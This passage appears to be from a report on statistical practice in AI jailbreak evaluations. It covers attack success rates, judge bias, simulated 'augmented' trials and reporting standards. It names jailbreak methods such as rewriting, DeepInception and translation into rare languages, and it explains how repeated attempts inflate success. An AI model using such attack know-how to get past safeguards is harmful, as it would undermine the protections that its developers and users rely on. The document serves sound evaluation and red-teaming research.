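| 0 jailbreaks in 20, full weight | 11.9% | 4.1% to 23.1% |
| 0 jailbreaks in 20, half weight | 15.6% | 5.5% to 29.8% |

In the second row, the earlier trials agree with the new ones and narrow the interval by more than a quarter. In the third row, they make B look safer than its own results suggest. If an update has raised the true rate to 30%, the third row's interval does not contain it. The earlier trials are real observations of a different system, so the evaluator has to judge whether the two systems are similar enough. Twenty new trials are a weak check on that judgment.

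### Borrowing and the false positive rate

Medical researchers borrow in the same way when they can recruit few patients. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) shows that borrowing typically cannot increase power if the test must keep its false positive rate below a fixed limit. In the paper's example, investigators give a drug to 40 children to test whether more than 20% respond. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults had responded. Without borrowing from that trial, the investigators declare success if at least 13 children respond.

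Counting each adult as half a child lowers the threshold to 12. A method that bases the amount of borrowing on how closely the two groups agree lowers it to 11. The last column of the table assumes a true response rate of 30%.

| Responders needed | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (no borrowing) | 4.3% | 42% |
| 12 (adults at half weight) | 8.8% | 56% |
| 11 (weight depends on agreement) | 16.1% | 69% |

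As with simulated patients, the extra power comes only from making success easier to declare. To bring the false positive rate back below 5%, the investigators must make the Bayesian criterion stricter, which returns the threshold to 13 and makes the test the same as the one without the adult data.

The proof resembles the earlier argument about simulated trials. The adult results are fixed before the paediatric trial begins, so any rule for using them amounts to a list of paediatric results that count as success. For a question like this one, a single test has the highest power against every true rate above 20% among all tests with the same limit on false positives. This uniformly most powerful test doesn't need the adult data, so no form of borrowing can achieve higher power under the same limit.

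Borrowing only when the two groups agree does not avoid the problem. In an artificial example, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues used adult data only if the two groups' observed response rates matched exactly. With the false positive rate held to 4.7%, 12 responders counted as a success but 13 did not, and the test had less power than the ordinary one.

The result extends to comparisons of two rates, such as the attack success rates of A and B, but there the best test is uniformly most powerful only among unbiased tests. An unbiased test is at least as likely to report a difference when one exists as when none does. In *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023) propose that anyone claiming a power gain should compare the borrowing test with an ordinary test that has the same raised false positive rate.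 In the example, an ordinary test with a threshold of 12 also has 56% power.

Larger gains are possible when several groups belong to the same experiment. In a basket trial, investigators test one treatment on several diseases at once, much as an evaluator might test one system on several categories of harm. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that no single test is best for every combination of effects. Investigators can therefore borrow between groups to increase power for the combinations they consider most relevant, but this reduces power for others. Most borrowing methods don't control false positives, so a procedure designed for multiple tests may be better when investigators need strict control.

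### The Bayesian reply

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that strict control of false positives is the wrong requirement when researchers have relevant earlier data. They don't conclude that researchers should stop borrowing from those data. Strict control guards against false positives when the true response rate is exactly 20%, even if the earlier data make that rate implausible. A Bayesian would weigh each possible rate by its plausibility and each error by its seriousness.

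Suppose the adult data justify an 80% probability that the response rate in children is 30%, and a 20% probability that it is 20%. Requiring 13 responders then gives the wrong answer 47% of the time, while borrowing, which lowers the requirement to 11, gives it 28% of the time. Borrowing reduces mistakes here even though it almost quadruples the false positive rate. If the two probabilities are reversed, requiring 13 responders is wrong 15% of the time and requiring 11 is wrong 19% of the time. The case for borrowing therefore depends on how far one can trust the earlier data.

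How much to borrow also depends on the harm each kind of error could do. Mistakenly declaring a system safe may do far more harm than ordering another round of tests, which is a reason to borrow data cautiously from a safer predecessor. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, propose a rule that sets the permitted increase in false positives, and the permitted loss of power, according to how strongly the new data conflict with the old.

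The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed some of this flexibility. In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, it accepted that a less strict limit on false positives may be appropriate when investigators use prior information. *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022) cites that guidance to support a reasonable increase in the false positive rate, provided investigators calculate the size of the increase. In a later draft on adaptive trials, which Kopp-Schneider and colleagues discuss, the FDA acknowledged that conventional limits reduce or eliminate the benefits of borrowing, and encouraged investigators to consult the agency early. For some epilepsy drugs, the FDA accepted comparisons with patients from past trials, although the false positive rate in such a design can in principle reach 100%.

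## Published practice and what a report should state

A regulator can judge a method that borrows earlier data only if the investigators explain how they used those data. Reports of AI evaluations often omit more basic information. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Almost no software for small evaluations quantifies uncertainty. Arawjo criticizes his own earlier tool for this too, because it draws bar charts without error bars.

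Leaving out the interval does less damage than adding simulated trials to the count. A reader who sees "9 of 20" can calculate the interval, and one who sees only "45%" can tell that something is missing. But if simulated trials turn the result into "90 of 200", the reader will calculate an interval that is too narrow and have no reason to doubt it. Published criticism of AI evaluations is mostly about missing uncertainty estimates, mismatched comparisons and unreliable judges, so it is not evidence that evaluators commonly enlarge datasets by simulation. The closest published proposal is by El Kababji and colleagues, for cancer trials with too few patients.

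### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity). In medicine, comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

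A well-known jailbreak paper reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods on the same model. The first method collected 392 responses to each prompt and used a scoring model to pick the one to judge, while the second collected one response per prompt. The first method had far more chances to succeed on each prompt, so the two rates cannot show which method makes a harmful response more likely.

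Repeated attempts can also make a jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from another study and sent each one 50 times, without any jailbreak, to one of the safest models in that study. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many of these methods did no better than resending the prompt without a jailbreak.

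Measurement validity depends on the prompts and the judge. In the same study, Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so the high success rate on these prompts was weak evidence that models were breaking the policy.

A judge can also be equally accurate on two systems and still favour one of them. In their example, both systems produce harmful output half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of each system's responses. Most of its errors on the first system are harmful responses that it misses, so it is expected to label 46% of that system's responses harmful. Most of its errors on the second are harmless responses that it flags, which raises the expected rate to 60%.

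Nguyen and colleagues showed in October 2026 that changing the procedure can reverse a ranking. They compared two jailbreak methods, rewriting and DeepInception, using the same model, judge and 50 prompts, but changed how many responses each method could collect.

| Procedure | Rewriting | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% (up to 25 responses per prompt) | 32% (1 response) |
| Revised | 16% (up to 5 responses) | 66% (5 responses) |

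Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, because they did not repeat the whole experiment. But the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain either gap, because an exact McNemar test on these counts would give p below 0.05 for both, in opposite directions, whichever prompts the two methods had in common. Testing more prompts would have made each ranking look more certain without showing which one answers the evaluator's question. The revised procedure also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

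The choice of judge mattered even more. One method, which translates prompts into less common languages, had a success rate of 96.0% across three models when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and the method dropped from first of eight to last. On one model, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but does not help anyone do harm. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the second judge either, so 2.7% may not be the correct rate.

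### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST invited comments until 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton researchers responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which goes through the draft practice by practice. According to the comment, NIST distinguishes variation due to random responses from variation due to the choice of items, and suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, releasing transcripts and qualifying claims.

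The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Two agents can have the same accuracy when one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. Developers can target the first agent's failures, but they cannot predict which tasks the second will fail. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how much each task's outcomes vary between runs. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times.

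Arawjo reports that proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce errors by automated judges. He objects that such guidance often does not specify methods, and that the concrete recommendations available mostly assume large benchmarks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links AI evaluation institutes from ten governments and regional bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends considering statistical power when choosing the number of items. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and recording every change made while refining a procedure. It excludes red-team tests and the interpretation of results, so it offers limited help with jailbreak comparisons.

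Neither the Network's advice on choosing benchmarks and designing a protocol nor the Princeton comment discusses simulated trials. NIST used simulated benchmark data in its February 2026 report on statistical models, but only to compare methods of analysis. In the same report, NIST argues that evaluators should state their statistical model and disclose its assumptions. An evaluator who followed that advice would have to disclose that 180 of 200 trials were simulated, and could not then defend an analysis that treats all 200 as independent. In November 2026, NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until 22 February.

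### What to state, and why

Statisticians already have a scheme for reporting simulations. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using Simulation Studies to Evaluate Statistical Methods*, recommend describing the aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures, or ADEMP for short. For a simulation that plans a new comparison of systems A and B, these would be:

- Aim: to choose the number of trials.
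- Data-generating mechanism: independent prompts with an assumed attack success rate for each system.
- Estimand (the quantity of interest): the difference between the two rates.
- Method: Fisher's exact test.
- Performance measures: power and the false positive rate.

A report that contains both real and simulated outcomes should also state the following.

- **The number of real trials and of independent units.** A total of 1,000 trials may consist of 20 prompts with 50 runs each. For claims about new prompts, these are worth only 20 independent trials if each prompt always gives the same outcome.
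- **What counts as a success.** The report should give the number of attempts per item, the judge's criteria and the judge's error rates on each system. Without these, readers cannot tell whether two attack success rates measure the same thing.
- **Observed and simulated results in separate columns.** If a report gives only a total of 90 jailbreaks in 200 trials, of which 180 were simulated, the 20 real trials could have contained any number of jailbreaks from 0 to 20.
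- **An interval based on the real trials.** It should allow for any grouping of the trials, because simulated outcomes do not reduce the uncertainty about the system.
- **The generating procedure, number of draws, random seed and code.** Other people can then reproduce the simulation. Choosing the seed in advance also prevents the evaluator from trying several and reporting the most favourable result.
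- **The Monte Carlo error.** For a false positive rate of 5% estimated from 10,000 simulated experiments, it is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. This describes the precision of the simulation and should not appear as the margin of error for the system's attack success rate.
- **The assumptions, with a sensitivity check.** In the running example, Fisher's test gives p = 0.18 for 9 jailbreaks against 4. If the judge had wrongly flagged two of A's responses, the correct counts would be 7 and 4, with p = 0.48. If it had missed two of A's jailbreaks, they would be 11 and 4, with p = 0.048. Two scoring errors could therefore change the conclusion.
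- **What the evaluator fixed in advance.** This includes the test, the number of trials and the rule for stopping. An evaluator who runs a z-test after every 20 trials per system, up to 100, and stops at the first p below 0.05 has a false positive rate of about 14%.
- **The population to which the claim extends.** A result for 20 fixed prompts is more precise than a result for all similar prompts, and neither covers attackers who change their approach after each refusal.

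### Two reports of the same 40 trials

The first report below is misleading, although its calculations are correct for a dataset of 400 independent trials.

> The team evaluated systems A and B on 200 trials each. System A produced the harmful output in 90 trials (45%) and system B in 40 (20%). The difference of 25 percentage points is highly significant (95% interval 16 to 34 points, p < 0.001), so system B is safer. The team used bootstrap augmentation to increase statistical power.

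The second report is sound. It includes invented details about the prompts and scoring, which the running example left open.

> The team drew 40 prompts at random from a collection of 300 single-message requests in English, each written independently. It gave 20 to system A and the other 20 to system B, with one trial per prompt. Two people scored every response without knowing which system had produced it, and they agreed on all 40. The team chose the number of trials and Fisher's exact test before the first run. The observed difference favours system B, but the data do not establish which system is safer on prompts of this kind. The results do not cover longer conversations or attackers who adapt their prompts. The team used simulation only to plan a larger comparison, assuming independent prompts and a true difference of 10 points. The code and random seed accompany the report.

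The second report also has a table.

| | Observed | Simulated, for planning only |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per system | 20 | 400 in each of 10,000 experiments |
| Rate for system A | 9 of 20, or 45% (95% interval 26% to 66%) | 45%, assumed |
| Rate for system B | 4 of 20, or 20% (95% interval 8% to 42%) | 35%, assumed |
| A minus B | 25 points (95% interval −4 to 49) | 10 points, assumed |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.18 | p below 0.05 in about 80% of experiments (Monte Carlo error 0.4 points) |

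The reports differ in five ways.

| | Misleading report | Sound report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Counts 180 simulated trials per system as real | Gives the 20 real trials per system |
| Uncertainty | Excludes a difference of zero | Includes zero and a slight advantage for A |
| Simulation | Mentions augmentation but not how many trials it added | Gives the assumptions, number of experiments, seed and code |
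| Population | Does not say what the prompts represent | Limits the claim to similar single-message requests |
| Conclusion | Says B is safer | Says the comparison is unresolved |

The first report discloses the augmentation, but this does not correct its interval or p-value. A reader cannot tell from the phrase "bootstrap augmentation" that only 20 trials per system were real. A reader who knew this could apply the correction for simulated data and find that the difference was no longer significant.

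### What a team can claim without more trials

Small teams that cannot afford hundreds of trials can still make several useful claims under strict reporting. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and it regards whether cheaper evaluations are acceptable as an open question.

One confirmed jailbreak shows that a system can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a result an existence proof, and their conditions for comparing rates do not apply to it. The team can report system A's nine jailbreaks to the developer, who can investigate each one without knowing A's exact attack success rate.

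Twenty trials may also be enough to show that a system falls far short of a fixed standard. Suppose a company requires an attack success rate of at most 10%. A system with a true rate of exactly 10% would produce nine or more jailbreaks in 20 independent trials only about 6 times in 100,000, so the team can confidently report that A fails. The same system would produce four or more jailbreaks 13% of the time, so B's result is inconclusive.

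A company that must choose between the systems now can reasonably choose B. If every rate was equally plausible for each system before testing, the posterior probability that B is less vulnerable than A is about 95%. This probability would be lower if the company had good reason to expect the two systems to be similar. The company should also consider the consequences of a wrong choice, and it can describe the choice as provisional. If it can do 20 more runs, giving B the prompts that A has already answered would allow a paired comparison.

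Teams can also combine their real trials. If five teams each tested both systems on 20 new prompts per system, they would have 100 independent trials per system. With true rates of 45% and 20%, Fisher's test would detect the difference about 95% of the time, compared with 29% for one team. The teams would need to use the same system versions, number of attempts and definition of success, and publish the outcome for every prompt so that others could check for duplicates. If each team instead published 200 outcomes per system without marking the 180 simulated ones, the combined dataset would contain 900 simulated trials and only 100 real ones per system.
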